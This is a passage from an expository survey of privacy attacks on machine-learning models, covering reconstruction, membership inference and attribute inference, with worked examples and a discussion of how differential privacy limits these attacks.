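The theorem's constants also conflict, so as stated it covers no learner. Its proof requires n to be at most 1/(13,824t²). The proof also uses a bound from Attias and colleagues, by which the scores of the n training records must add up to at least 2t on average. But because the records are random, their contributions partly cancel, and the average total cannot exceed 144t²√n. Both bounds can hold only if n is at least 1/(5,184t²), which is more than the proof allows. The reduction for an explicit list does not use these constants. It should still work with the test from Attias and colleagues, because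 100 records from a long random list look to the learner like 100 records from the original distribution.

### Making a learner immune on one distribution

In the results of Attias and colleagues and of Levi and Dagan, the learner is fixed first, and the attacker then finds a distribution on which it leaks. Levi and Dagan also proved that, with somewhat more data, no single distribution exposes every learner, so the attacker has to choose the distribution after the learner is fixed.

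Suppose everyone knows a particular distribution D, and the hospital wants to leak nothing when its patients come from D. It calculates the best model for D in advance, without using any patient's data. When the training records arrive, it compares their average with D's average. If the two are close, it publishes the model it calculated in advance. Otherwise it trains as usual.

On D, this hospital almost always publishes the same model, so an attacker learns only that the records passed the check. The method is also accurate on every other distribution. If records from another distribution pass the check, that distribution's average must be close to D's, so the model for D does nearly as well there. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the published model's average penalty exceeds the best possible one by at most 4t. For t = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the method needs about 14,700 records.

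These theorems therefore show that a learner guaranteed to be accurate on every distribution must leak on some of them, but not that a particular model trained on particular data leaks.

The assumption that the attacker knows the distribution exactly is easier to drop. Levi and Dagan proved that samples can replace this knowledge in their category construction, although the proof relies on the same constants. The number of samples needed grows only polynomially but is large. With n = 100, δ = 0.01 and 10¹⁶ values per record, their formulas give about 4 billion samples from the original distribution and 18 million from the one with categories, times an unspecified constant. The attacker must still know which values belong to which block.

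### Did the model supply the record, or did the attacker have it already?

Kaplan and colleagues had described an attacker with a similar list in 2025, to illustrate what they think is wrong with such results. They start with a release that seems to memorize a great deal. Suppose each of 100 patients answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and all the answers are independent coin tosses. The hospital groups the questions in pairs and publishes, for each patient, a 1 where the two answers in a pair differ and a 0 where they agree. If a patient's first eight answers are 10 11 00 01, the published row for that patient begins 1001.

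By the measure of Brown and colleagues, the release memorizes 5,000 of the 10,000 bits. It also allows almost perfect membership inference, because someone who has a patient's answers can check whether they fit one of the published rows, and a stranger's answers would fit one by chance only about once in 11 trillion times. Yet the release doesn't help anyone guess any single answer. If a patient's first two answers differ, yes then no is as likely as no then yes, and no attacker can expect to get noticeably more than half of a patient's answers right.

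If the attacker also has a list of a million possible sets of answers, including those of the 100 patients, they can check the whole list against the published rows and find all 100 patients, with about a 1 in 11 million chance of any false match. Kaplan and colleagues ask whether this attacker has extracted the records from the release or already had them as side information. We can measure how much the list and the release each contribute in bits. Without the list, the attacker has 100 bits of uncertainty about a patient's answers. The list reduces this to about 20 bits, because a million possibilities remain, and the release supplies only those last 20.

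The paper's own definition, Bayesian extraction safety, uses the same inequality as Narcissus resiliency, but D is also random. D is drawn from a wider family, called the prior, and then both the training set S and the fresh dataset T are drawn from D. The attacker knows the prior but not D.

In a second version, the attacker may have any side information K, but recovering a record z counts only if K had not already given most of it away:

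h(z | K, the other records) ≥ ξ · h(z | the other records)

Here h is the surprisal, the number of bits of information in learning that the record is z, and ξ is a number that the designer chooses. For the attacker with the list, the left side is about 20 bits and the surprisal on the right is 100. If ξ is 0.5, the right side is 50 bits and the attack doesn't count, but if ξ is 0.1, the right side is 10 bits and it does. So the designer again has to choose a threshold, as in the definition that Cohen and colleagues tried before Narcissus resiliency. Kaplan and colleagues admit that the comparison they chose is "somewhat arbitrary".

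### Fingerprinting attacks

The proof by Attias and colleagues uses a technique from fingerprinting codes, which were developed to trace pirated copies to the people who leaked them. Kaplan and colleagues argue that attacks of this type are membership inference, not reconstruction. To show the difference, they study a standard hard case for privacy, which they call the Tardos prior. Each of d yes-or-no questions has its own randomly chosen probability of a "yes". N records are generated from these probabilities, and the hospital receives n of them.

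Suppose the hospital publishes the exact share of its patients who answered yes to each question. When d is large enough, a fingerprinting attacker can use these shares to tell whether a given record was included. But the attacker can't tell from them which answers came from the same patient. If 40% of patients have a cough and 30% have a sore knee, every way of matching the coughs with the sore knees is equally likely. Kaplan and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows only the prior will almost certainly get at least 4% of the answers wrong for every patient. For less exact guesses, the attacker does about as well against a fresh dataset, judged by a slightly looser standard.

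An attacker who knows every record but one can find the last by subtraction, so exact shares are no longer safe. Kaplan and colleagues proved that adding noise to each share prevents this kind of reconstruction, as defined by their second definition. The noise only has to make each answer differentially private on its own. With 1,000 questions and ε = 0.1 for each, the guarantee for a whole record weakens to ε = 100. This allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of more than 10⁴³, so it guarantees nothing about membership. The hospital can therefore prevent reconstruction without the additional patients it would need to prevent membership inference, whose number would grow in proportion to the number of questions or some power of it.

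Kaplan and colleagues stress that their definition is not a definition of privacy, since an attacker may still learn sensitive facts about the sample. They dispute whether the theorem of Attias and colleagues shows that learners must memorize their data or only that learners must allow membership inference, but they don't dispute the theorem itself.

### Do the two papers conflict?

| | Levi and Dagan | Kaplan and colleagues |
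|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution | The attacker, for each learner | Nature, from a prior that everyone knows |
| What the attacker knows about it | The full list of candidates, or the structure of every category | Only the prior, or side information that must leave enough of the record unknown |
| Which learners | Every learner that is accurate on all distributions | Learners that publish exact or noisy averages |
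| What counts as success | Producing exact training records | Producing records, exactly or nearly, that the attacker did not mostly know already |
| Result | The attack works | The attack fails |

The results are compatible. The Tardos prior also produces a list of N random records from which the training set is drawn, much as in Levi and Dagan's first construction. An attacker who has the list can run a fingerprinting test on each record and pick out the patients. Without the list, no one can reconstruct a patient's answers to within 4% from the same published averages.

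A real attacker might have such a list. Suppose an insurer holds complete medical files on a million people, and a clinic has trained a model on 100 of them. The insurer could use Levi and Dagan's attack to identify those 100, which would do harm if the clinic treats only one disease. But the insurer would learn nothing new about the files' contents, so this attack is better called membership inference than reconstruction.

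The construction with categories is a harder case for Kaplan and colleagues. With 10¹⁶ values per record, each category has 10,000 blocks. An attacker who knows the blocks still lacks 10,000 bits about each record and can get them only from the model. Someone who knew only the rules for building the distribution would be unsure of nearly all 10¹⁶ values. Knowing the blocks therefore leaves about one trillionth of the original uncertainty, and the attack would not count for any ordinary value of ξ. But an attacker who reads 10,000 unknown bits about someone from a model has learned a great deal from it, so this ratio would be a poor guide if Levi and Dagan's constants can be repaired.

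## Can training records be recovered without knowing the data distribution?

An attacker who has a list of candidate records can get most of a record's information from the list and very little from the model. The less an attacker knows about the data beforehand, the harder it is to attribute a successful attack to that knowledge. The table orders attackers from most to least informed.

| What the attacker knows about the data | How it helps |
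|---|---|
| Every record except one | The attacker can work out the missing record's effect on the model |
| Samples from the same or a similar distribution | The attacker can learn what a typical record looks like |
| Only the format, such as "yes or no" or "pixel values from 0 to 1" | The attacker can reject impossible records |
| Not even the format | The attacker has to accept any numbers that fit the model |

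### One missing record

Balle and colleagues, who proposed reconstruction robustness, also carried out attacks with all the records but one. For simple models, the attacker can calculate the missing record exactly. Suppose a clinic uses four patients' records to fit a straight line that predicts how many nights a patient will stay. The published line is

nights = 0.5 + number of earlier admissions

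and the attacker knows the first three patients.

| Patient | Earlier admissions | Nights | Prediction | Error (prediction minus nights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, makes the errors add up to zero. They also add up to zero when each is multiplied by that patient's number of earlier admissions. The three known errors add up to 0.5, so the fourth is −0.5. The three known products add up to 3, so the fourth is −3, and the patient must have had −3 ÷ −0.5 = 6 earlier admissions. The line predicts 6.5 nights for this patient, which is 0.5 too few, so the actual stay was 7.

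The attacker did not need to know which kinds of patient are common. Balle and colleagues proved that a similar calculation works for linear and logistic regression with any number of values per record, if the developer has found the exact best fit and the model includes a constant term. It works equally well when the model has not overfitted. It fails if the model's error on the missing record is exactly zero, because that record then has no effect on these sums.

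Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to recover the unknown record. Their attacker adds a comparison image to the known records, trains a model on them, and repeats this with thousands of different images. The second network learns to reconstruct the added image from each model's parameters. The attacker then gives it the real model's parameters.

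They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos. As a baseline guess, they used whichever of the attacker's known images was closest to the missing one. This baseline is demanding because nobody could choose that image without seeing the missing one. The table gives the average squared pixel difference between the guess and the missing image.

| Guess | Handwritten digits | Colour photos |
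|---|---|---|
| Closest image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attack using only the model's outputs | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Attack on a model with ReLU neurons | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attack without the model's starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The standard attack clearly extracted information about the missing image from the model. The digit classifier had barely overfitted, with accuracy on new images within one percentage point of its accuracy on the training images. But the models were small, and the photo classifier was right only about 40% of the time.

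The attack also depended on knowing the starting weights, the random numbers from which training begins. Without them, even 5 million comparison models did not help. Real attackers may know these weights when a developer trains a public model further on private data.

This attacker needs comparison images as well as the known records. About 8,000 were enough to beat the baseline on digits, and about 10,000 on photos. They didn't have to come from the same distribution as the training records. When Balle and colleagues replaced the comparison photos with ones from CIFAR-100, which shows other kinds of objects, the results hardly changed.

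Samples can also make a failed attack look successful. When Balle and colleagues trained the digit classifier with strong differential privacy, the attack still produced realistic digits, but not the ones it was meant to recover. The second network had learned from the samples what digits look like, so a realistic picture is not evidence that the model leaked a training record.

Samples can also replace knowledge of the distribution in membership inference. Dwork and colleagues describe an attack on published averages that needs only the average of about as many reference records as the dataset contains, provided each record has enough independent values. Samples may help even more in inferring a single hidden attribute, because an attacker might guess it from the samples without any model.

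### Rebuilding secrets from noisy counts

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that an attacker with no samples from the data distribution and no knowledge of it can recover a yes-or-no secret about nearly everyone in a dataset from noisy counts. The attacker already knows the other details in each record, such as age and district.

Suppose a hospital has four patients, Ana, Carl, Dina and Emil, and everyone except Carl has tuberculosis. The hospital answers questions about how many of them have it, but changes each count by at most one, and the attacker knows this. There are 16 possible lists of who has tuberculosis, and the attacker crosses out every list that doesn't fit an answer.

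| Who the question covers | True count | Hospital's answer | Lists that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ana and Carl | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Carl and Dina | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first answer means that at least three of the four are ill. The second rules out Ana and Carl both being ill, so one of them is healthy, and Dina and Emil are ill. The third rules out Carl and Dina both being ill, so Carl is healthy and Ana is ill. This leaves only the true list, even though every answer was wrong.

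The noise happened to help here. If the hospital had given the three true counts, several lists would have fitted them. In larger datasets the attacker can rely less on luck. Suppose there are 100 patients, and the attacker asks how many are ill in every possible group and gets answers within 5 of the truth. A list that is wrong about 21 patients makes the same mistake about at least 11 of them. Say it shows 11 ill patients as healthy. One of the questions covered exactly those 11, and the answer was at least 6. The list implies a count of 0, which is more than 5 away, so the attacker rules the list out. Every remaining list is therefore right about at least 80 patients.

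In practice, the attacker can't ask about every group, because 100 patients form about 10^30 groups. Dinur and Nissim therefore gave an efficient version of the attack, which needs a number of random questions proportional to the number of patients but requires more accurate answers. Dwork and colleagues proved a similar result for a 2008 refinement of the attack. With 10,000 patients and 20,000 suitable counts, each within 5 of the truth, the attacker gets at most 400 patients wrong.

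These attacks stop working when the error reaches roughly the square root of the number of patients, which is also about how far a random sample strays from its population. If 10% of the patients in D have tuberculosis, the number of cases among 10,000 patients will typically differ from 1,000 by about 30. Someone studying D therefore gains little from an answer within 5 of the sample's true count. Adding noise of about 30 would raise the typical error about the population only from 30 to about 42, and the guarantee for the attack would no longer hold. Population research therefore doesn't need much of the accuracy that the attack exploits.

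The attack works for every possible list of secrets. As Dwork and colleagues point out, it therefore can't depend on correlations between the secrets and anything else. It would work just as well if a coin toss had decided each patient's diagnosis. Imputation would then be right half the time, and any accuracy the attacker achieved above that could come only from the answers.

Stopping this attack is not enough to protect privacy. In *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (2020), Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues imagine a system that answers every question from a random half of the records. No attacker could reconstruct the other half, but the system might reveal everything about the half it uses. They also report that some of them successfully attacked Diffix, a commercial system designed to answer statistical questions without exposing anyone.

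Trained models can give an attacker the same kind of equations as counts do. If a hospital publishes a logistic regression that predicts a secret diagnosis, each coefficient gives the attacker one equation in the patients' diagnoses. With enough of these equations, the attacker can solve for the diagnoses.

### Solving a network's weights for its training images

In a neural network, the equations are more complicated and the attacker has to find whole records. Niv Haim and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2022. It uses the network's final weights and doesn't need the starting weights or any samples.

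The network sorts records into two classes. It gives a record x a score, Φ(θ; x), where θ is the list of all its weights, and the sign of the score decides the class. Write y = 1 or y = −1 for the correct class. Engineers often go on training after the network has classified every training record correctly. Mathematicians have proved that, for certain networks, the weights then approach the proportions of a solution to a particular problem: keep the weights as small as possible while making y × Φ(θ; x) at least 1 for every training record. Such a solution satisfies

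θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(θ; x₁) + … + λₙyₙ∇Φ(θ; xₙ), with every λ at least 0

Here ∇Φ(θ; x) lists how fast the score of x changes with each weight. The coefficient λ is zero for any record whose score is above the required minimum. The weights are therefore a weighted sum of contributions from the remaining records, which lie "on the margin" between the classes, and the attack can recover only those records.

The attacker knows θ and can calculate ∇Φ for any invented record. The attack starts with random candidates, then adjusts them and their λs to bring the sum as close to θ as possible.

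*Data Reconstruction: Identifiability and Optimization with Sample Splitting* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Its networks for colour photos have about 4.1 million weights, and each weight gives one equation. The attack uses at least twice as many candidates as training images. For 500 training images, that means 1,000 candidates, each with 3,072 pixel values and one λ, or about 3.1 million unknowns. For 1,000 training images, the unknowns would outnumber the equations, which helps explain why networks trained on fewer images are easier to attack.

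Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution, because some equations may repeat the same information. Yet Haim's team recovered many recognisable training images. Their attack also used a little prior knowledge, starting from candidates of about the right size and penalising pixel values outside the valid range.

### False solutions

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Prior, No Leakage* that without this prior knowledge, the equations can have infinitely many solutions. They construct false solutions by merging records or splitting them.

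Both methods rely on how ReLU neurons work: they output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive ones unchanged. As long as a change to a record doesn't switch any neuron on or off, the record's contribution to the sum changes linearly. Suppose each record is a single number, and two training records of the same class switch on the same neurons.

| Records | Their λs | Total λ | Sum of λ × record |
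|---|---|---|---|
| True records: 2 and 6 | 1 and 3 | 4 | 20 |
| After merging: 5 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| After splitting: 3 and 7 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 20 |

The equations depend only on the two totals, so they can't distinguish these sets.

How far we can split a record usually depends on when a neuron switches on or off, but some changes affect no neuron. Suppose the top left pixel is black, with the value 0, in every training image. Under the equations, all the weights on that pixel must then be zero, so the pixel has no effect on the network. We could replace every image with two copies, one with 1,000 in that pixel and one with −1,000, and the equations would still hold.

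Refael and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer ReLU networks that satisfy the equations exactly. If the training records leave at least one direction unused, there are false solutions in which every record is arbitrarily far from every training record. This condition is easy to meet. For example, 500 images can't span a space of 3,072 dimensions, even if no pixel is always black.

They also covered networks that satisfy the equations only approximately, and found that the guaranteed splitting distance can grow as training gets closer to an exact solution. They concluded that thoroughly trained networks are harder to attack. However, the theorems show only that false solutions exist, not how often an attack will find one.

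One experiment used a network trained on 500 artificial records, each a point at distance 1 from the origin in 784 dimensions. The attack started from candidates at various distances from the origin. All the runs fitted the equations about equally well, but the reconstructions were worse when the starting distance was further from 1. The runs ended with a mismatch of 330 to 332, whereas an exact solution would have a mismatch of zero, so the runs may have got stuck before reaching either the true records or one of the theorem's false solutions.

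Another experiment added a constant to every pixel value in the CIFAR-10 training images and ran the attack without prior knowledge. With a shift of 0.5, the results vaguely resembled a few training images, and with a shift of 5 the attack failed completely. Many of the reconstructions looked like averages of several images, as the merging construction predicts.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team didn't train a network on the shifted images. They took the network that Haim's team had trained on the original images and edited the biases (constants) in its first layer so that each shifted image got the same score as its original had. They argue that training on the shifted images would have produced the same network, but in general it would not.

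For example, suppose two one-pixel images, with values 1 and 3, contribute to a neuron's weight with factors of 2 and −1. The equations require a weight of 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. Adding 5 to each pixel gives values of 6 and 8, which require a weight of 2 × 6 − 1 × 8 = 4, but editing the bias leaves the weight at −1. The shifted images then no longer solve the equations, so the attack could fail for that reason rather than because the attacker lacks prior knowledge.

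Shen and colleagues provide better evidence that fitting the equations more closely doesn't always improve an attacker's reconstructions. When they ran Haim's attack on networks trained on 500 images, the mismatch in the equations fell steadily, but the reconstructions improved at first and then got worse.

### When the records can be recovered

Shen and colleagues also studied when the equations have only one solution. They considered two-layer networks in which each neuron raises its input to a fixed power.

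If the power is 1, the equations determine only a weighted sum of the records. If it is 2, they determine a table of sums of products, which many sets of records can share. For example, two perpendicular records of length 1 with equal weights give the same table however we rotate the pair. If the power is 3 or more, the equations can determine the records on the margin uniquely. Splitting 5 into 3 and 7, as above, would change the sum of cubes from 4 × 5³ = 500 to 2 × 3³ + 2 × 7³ = 740.

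The theorem requires every record to have length 1, no record to be a combination of the others, and the network to be wide enough. With a cubic activation function, the network needs at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons, where d is the number of values in a record. That is about 4.7 million neurons for a CIFAR-10 photo, while the experiments used 1,000 per layer.

The conditions are even stricter and require exactly d records on the margin, or 3,072 for these photos. Each neuron's weights are a combination of those records, so the neurons can be varied enough for the theorem only if the records span all d dimensions, which takes at least d records. No record may be a combination of the others, so there can't be more than d. Refael and colleagues' theorem needs at least one direction that the records don't span, so no training set satisfies the conditions of both theorems.

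A third result concerns networks in which the developer trains only the last layer and leaves the first at its random starting values. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the network is wide enough, an attacker can, with high probability, approximately recover every training record. Earlier guarantees of this sort applied only to infinitely wide networks.

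| | False solutions far from the data | One exact solution | Approximate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Two layers of weights, ReLU neurons | Two layers of weights, neurons that raise their input to the third power or higher | Random first layer, trained last layer, smooth neurons with bounded output |
| What the attacker knows | The final weights | The final weights, and that every record has length 1 | The starting and final weights, the number of records and their common length |
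| Training records | Leave a direction unused | Exactly d on the margin, none a combination of the others | At least a fixed distance apart, each with a large enough effect on the weights |
| Width | Any | At least about d²/2 neurons for cubes | Grows with d and steeply with the number of records |

All three theorems assume that training has reached an exact solution. The recovery theorem also assumes that the attacker's search finds the best possible fit, which is hard to guarantee in practice. Under its formula, recovering ten CIFAR-10 photos would take at least 7.9 billion neurons, multiplied by a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant. Approximate recovery means that the error is smaller than the minimum distance between training records, so a reconstruction could still miss many details.

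The paper's experiments attack much smaller networks. Tansley and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks on 10 or 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that the reconstructions improved as the networks got wider, and were reasonable even with five layers. Their attacker always knew the starting weights, and the theorem doesn't cover these networks, so the results show only that recovery is possible in some small cases.

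They also found that an attacker can learn from the model itself which directions the training records vary in. Every training step changes the first layer's weights by a combination of the training records, so the total change reveals these directions. In a test with records of 60 values that varied in only 30 directions, the attacker identified those directions from the weights. By searching only within them, the attacker could get good reconstructions from networks about half as wide. The false solutions in Refael and colleagues' theorem lie outside the records' directions, so an attacker who restricted the search this way would avoid them.

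### How little do real attackers know?

Real attackers often don't know the data distribution. A clinic for a rare disease may hold the only large collection of records from patients with that disease, and an outsider may have no sample of them. Attacks that need less information therefore apply to more people and models.

These attacks also give clearer evidence about where a record came from. Kaplan and colleagues could ask whether an attacker with a list of candidates had extracted a record or already had it. This is much less in doubt when the attacker starts with random pixels and ends with a recognisable training photo, because nobody can work out what is in the photo just from knowing that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

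An attack that succeeds when the attacker knows the whole data distribution may fail without that knowledge, so theorems about such attackers can't replace studies of attackers who lack it.

However, failure without any prior knowledge is only slightly reassuring, because anyone would know some things, such as the range of pixel values in an ordinary image file. In the black pixel example, this rules out the false solution, since one copy of each image must have a value below 0. Two images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 also can't be more than about 55 units apart, so the remaining false solutions can't be arbitrarily far away. Merged images are harder to reject, because the average of two valid images is also valid.

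Refael and colleagues suggest that developers could shift their training data by a secret amount to hide its range, but they warn that an attacker might work out the range from the model. If the shift is the same number for every pixel, an attacker could also try many values and look for recognisable pictures.

Medical records have even stricter formats than photos. Ages are whole numbers, diagnoses come from published lists of codes, and many entries are simply yes or no. Dinur and Nissim's attack relies on knowing that the entries are yes or no. Without that knowledge, the hospital's three answers would also fit a list that gives Ana, Carl, Dina and Emil the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.1. Once the attacker knows that each value must be 0 or 1, only the true list fits. A developer who tests a model against uninformed attackers should therefore at least tell them the format of the records.

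## When an attack guesses a hidden attribute, did it read the record or fill in a blank?

An attacker often has most of a person's record already and wants one more fact. For example, an insurer might know a customer's age, weight and medicines, and want to know which variant of a gene they carry. Population patterns are often enough to guess a single missing value, though not a whole photo, so a correct guess is weak evidence that the attacker got the value from that person's record.

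### Guessing a gene from a drug dose

Warfarin prevents blood clots. Too little may lead to a stroke and too much may cause uncontrolled bleeding, but one patient may need ten times as much as another. Genes explain part of the difference, so an international group of researchers published a linear regression that predicts a patient's dose from details such as age, height, weight, race, other medicines and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9.

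Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, tested whether an attacker could run such a model backwards. They fitted it to 2,644 of the group's patients and kept another 853 for comparison. Their attacker knows a patient's usual dose, some or all of the patient's other non-genetic details, how common each variant is, and how large the model's errors tend to be. The attacker enters each possible variant into the model, compares the predicted dose with the real one, and picks the variant with the highest value of

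(how common the variant is) × (how likely the real dose is, given the predicted dose)

If other details are missing too, the attacker adds up this product over all their possible values.

Everyone has two copies of VKORC1, and each copy is type G or type A, so there are three combinations. The invented figures below are for a patient who takes 25 mg a week. They assume the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg.

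| Combination | How common it is | Dose the model predicts | Relative likelihood of a 25 mg dose | Probability after using the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 32% | 45 mg | 0.14 | 7% |
| A/G | 36% | 35 mg | 0.61 | 38% |
| A/A | 32% | 25 mg | 1.00 | 55% |

Without the model, the attacker's best guess would be A/G. The low dose makes A/A the better guess.

In the real data, guessing the most common VKORC1 combination for every patient was right for 36% of them. The attack was right for up to 58%, only about 5 percentage points below a regression that the team had trained on the patients' data to predict VKORC1. For CYP2C9, guessing the most common combination was right for 75% of patients, and neither the attack nor a regression trained to predict that gene was more accurate.

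The attack on VKORC1 was about 3 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for the 853 others. It was still more accurate for training patients, on average, when the team divided the patients in many other ways, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Fredrikson and colleagues then trained the regression with differential privacy. At ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 was only about 5 points better than guessing the most common combination, and it was no more accurate for training patients than for others. To see how the noise would affect patients, the team simulated 90 days of treatment with starting doses chosen by the models and with the usual fixed starting dose. They used the simulated clotting measurements to estimate each patient's risk of stroke, bleeding and death. At ε = 5 and below, the noisy models raised these risks by up to 26% compared with the fixed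 dose. They showed benefits only at ε = 20 and above, where the attack worked almost as well as it did without noise.

Frank McSherry responded to this line of research in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*. According to Jayaraman and Evans, he argues that this kind of statistical inference is just "science" and should not count as a privacy threat.

The warfarin figures mostly support him. The attack improved on the simple guess by 22 points, and roughly 19 of those points also applied to patients whose records the model had never used. The attacker guesses the gene from the same link between gene and dose that doctors need to treat patients, so noise heavy enough to hide the link from the attacker also hid it from the doctors. The other 3 points suggest that the model revealed something about the patients in its training data that it did not reveal about anyone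 else.

### Two ways to measure what the attacker gained

Yeom and colleagues proposed a measure that keeps only those last 3 points. They define an attacker's advantage in attribute inference as

Pr[correct guess | record from S] − Pr[correct guess | record from D]

The attacker uses the same model and method for both groups. If the attacker's guesses are as accurate for Ben, who was never a patient, as for Ana, the advantage is zero, even if that accuracy is high. Differential privacy limits this advantage, as it limits the advantage in membership inference.

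Jayaraman and Evans ask instead how much better the attacker does with the model than by imputation, which uses the same side information but no model:

Pr[correct guess | with the model] − Pr[correct guess | without the model]

This is the kind of comparison that Kenny and colleagues made in the census dispute, while Yeom's is closer to the one that Bun and colleagues wanted. The two measures fit together, because we can split the attacker's total gain on training records into two parts:

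- success on new records minus success without the model, which is what the attacker gained from population patterns
- success on training records minus success on new records, which is what the attacker gained from the training records themselves

For the warfarin model, the two parts are about 19 and 3 points. McSherry's argument is about the larger part, and he could accept that the smaller one is leakage.

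The larger part depends heavily on how well the attacker could have guessed without the model, and 36% is a low baseline. The A type of VKORC1 is far more common among people of East Asian descent than among people of African descent. An attacker who knew this could have used a patient's race to beat 36% without seeing the model. Some of the 19 points may therefore reflect information available in a genetics textbook.

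### Testing attacks against imputation

Jayaraman and Evans used imputation as the baseline for a series of attacks. They assembled 925,128 hospital records from Texas and trained a small neural network on 50,000 of them to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker knows everything in a patient's record except ethnicity and tries to infer whether the patient is Hispanic. About 28% of the patients are Hispanic.

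Earlier attacks did badly on this test. Always guessing "not Hispanic" was right for 72% of patients, as was imputation with a neural network. An attack by Yeom and colleagues, which tries each value and keeps the most common one that passes a membership test, was right for only 58%. The best black-box attack multiplied the model's confidence by the probability from imputation and was right for 74%. Previous studies had counted correct guesses as evidence of leakage without checking whether imputation would also have been right.

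Average accuracy can also hide a serious risk. An attacker who wants to find members of a minority only needs to be right about a few people. Jayaraman and Evans gave each attacker 10,000 patients from the training data and asked for the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. Precision is the share of those 100 who were actually Hispanic, and picking at random would give a precision of 28%.

They compared three methods:

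- The imputation attacker has a sample of other patients' complete records and trains a separate network on it to predict ethnicity.
- The black-box attacker enters each patient as Hispanic and checks how confident the model is in the procedure that the patient really had.
- The white-box attacker looks inside the model for neurons that respond to ethnicity. This attacker also has a sample of complete records, enters all of them as Hispanic, and finds the ten neurons whose activity best separates the patients who really are Hispanic from the rest. The activity of those ten neurons then gives each target a score.

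The attackers can also combine a score from the model with imputation, for example by training a decision tree on both.

| Attack | Precision with 5,000 sample records | With 500 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box alone | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Black-box and imputation (decision tree) | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box alone | 49% | 52% | 47% |
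| White-box and imputation (decision tree) | 64% | 51% | 50% |

The black-box attack alone was no better than picking patients at random. With 5,000 sample records, the combined white-box attack scored 64% and imputation 62%, a gap smaller than the 4 or 5 points by which results typically varied between runs. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the white-box attacks do not outperform imputation by an attacker with this much data. But with 500 or 50 records, the white-box attacks were clearly better.

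### Why the model helps most when the attacker knows least

The model was fitted to 50,000 records, about 14,000 of them from Hispanic patients, so it captures in detail how patients' attributes are related. An attacker with 5,000 records can work out most of the useful patterns without the model. An attacker with 50 has only about 14 Hispanic patients to learn from, and imputation from so few did worse than chance. But those 50 records are enough to find some neurons that respond to ethnicity, which lets the attacker use the pattern the model has already learned.

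When the white-box attacker with 500 records multiplied the two scores instead of using a decision tree, its precision was 62%, the same as imputation achieved with 5,000 records. Access to the model therefore helped about as much as another 4,500 patients' records, although the 62% figure varied by about 8 points between runs.

Jayaraman and Evans found an even larger gap in census data, where the attacker had to find Asian people, who made up 6% of the records. With a sample of 500 records, imputation had a precision of 25% and the white-box attack 82%. But imputation did better with 50 records (55%) than with 500, which suggests that the method was unstable. An attacker with 500 records could have used only 50 of them, so a fairer baseline would be at least 55%, which still leaves the white-box attack 27 points ahead.

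These results don't show that the model stored anyone's ethnicity. To check, the team picked out patients whom imputation rated as probably not Hispanic but the white-box attack confidently rated as Hispanic. An average run had about 76 such patients, of whom about 39 were Hispanic. The team removed those 39 from the training data and trained the model again. The attack still exposed about 23 of them in the same way, and it exposed about 11 patients it had not exposed before. Its overall precision hardly changed.

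For the 23, the model's information must have come from other people's records. The other 16 are harder to interpret. The model might have depended on their own records, but retraining a network can also change its predictions by chance. Jayaraman and Evans attribute the attack's success to population patterns, and their comparison of training and non-training records supports this.

### Why differential privacy does not stop the attack

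Jayaraman and Evans repeated the white-box attack on a hospital model trained with differential privacy at ε = 1. With 5,000 sample records, the attack alone had a precision of 49% on patients in the training data and 48% on other patients. By Yeom's measure, the advantage was 1 point, as expected from a private model.

With 50 sample records, the same attack had a precision of 46% on training patients, compared with 24% for imputation, so by the other measure the attacker gained 22 percentage points from the model. Picking patients at random would have had a precision of 28%, which is better than imputation, but the gain over that was still 18 points.

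The figures are consistent because the pattern that links ethnicity to other details comes from thousands of patients, and differential privacy hides only the effect of any one patient. In the census data, the private model was slightly easier to attack than the ordinary one. Its ten most useful neurons had an average correlation with Asian race of 0.38, compared with 0.29 in the ordinary model. Jayaraman and Evans suggest that the noise may have accidentally strengthened this correlation.

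In the warfarin study, by contrast, differential privacy at ε = 1 nearly stopped the attack. The methods differed, but the size of the dataset probably matters too. Noise that hides one patient among 2,644 distorts the overall pattern more than noise that hides one among 50,000. An organisation that sees an attack fail against a private model should therefore check whether the model still works. If the noise has erased the population patterns, that may be why the attack failed, and it could succeed again once more data restores them.

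Jayaraman and Evans partly agree with McSherry. When the data distribution is public, they see no added risk in releasing a model that only reproduces it. But a hospital's patients may follow patterns that outsiders can't observe, and then the model makes the guess possible. The remedy also depends on the source of the information. People can withhold their own records, but only limits on who can use the model, or on what it reveals, would protect Ben.

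### Ideal and practical imputation

Few real attackers have a random sample from the same distribution as the training data. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, 2025) therefore distinguishes two baselines. In ideal imputation, the attacker's sample has the same distribution as the training data, overall and within every group. In practical imputation, the distributions differ, for example because the attacker can get records only from another region or a different kind of hospital.

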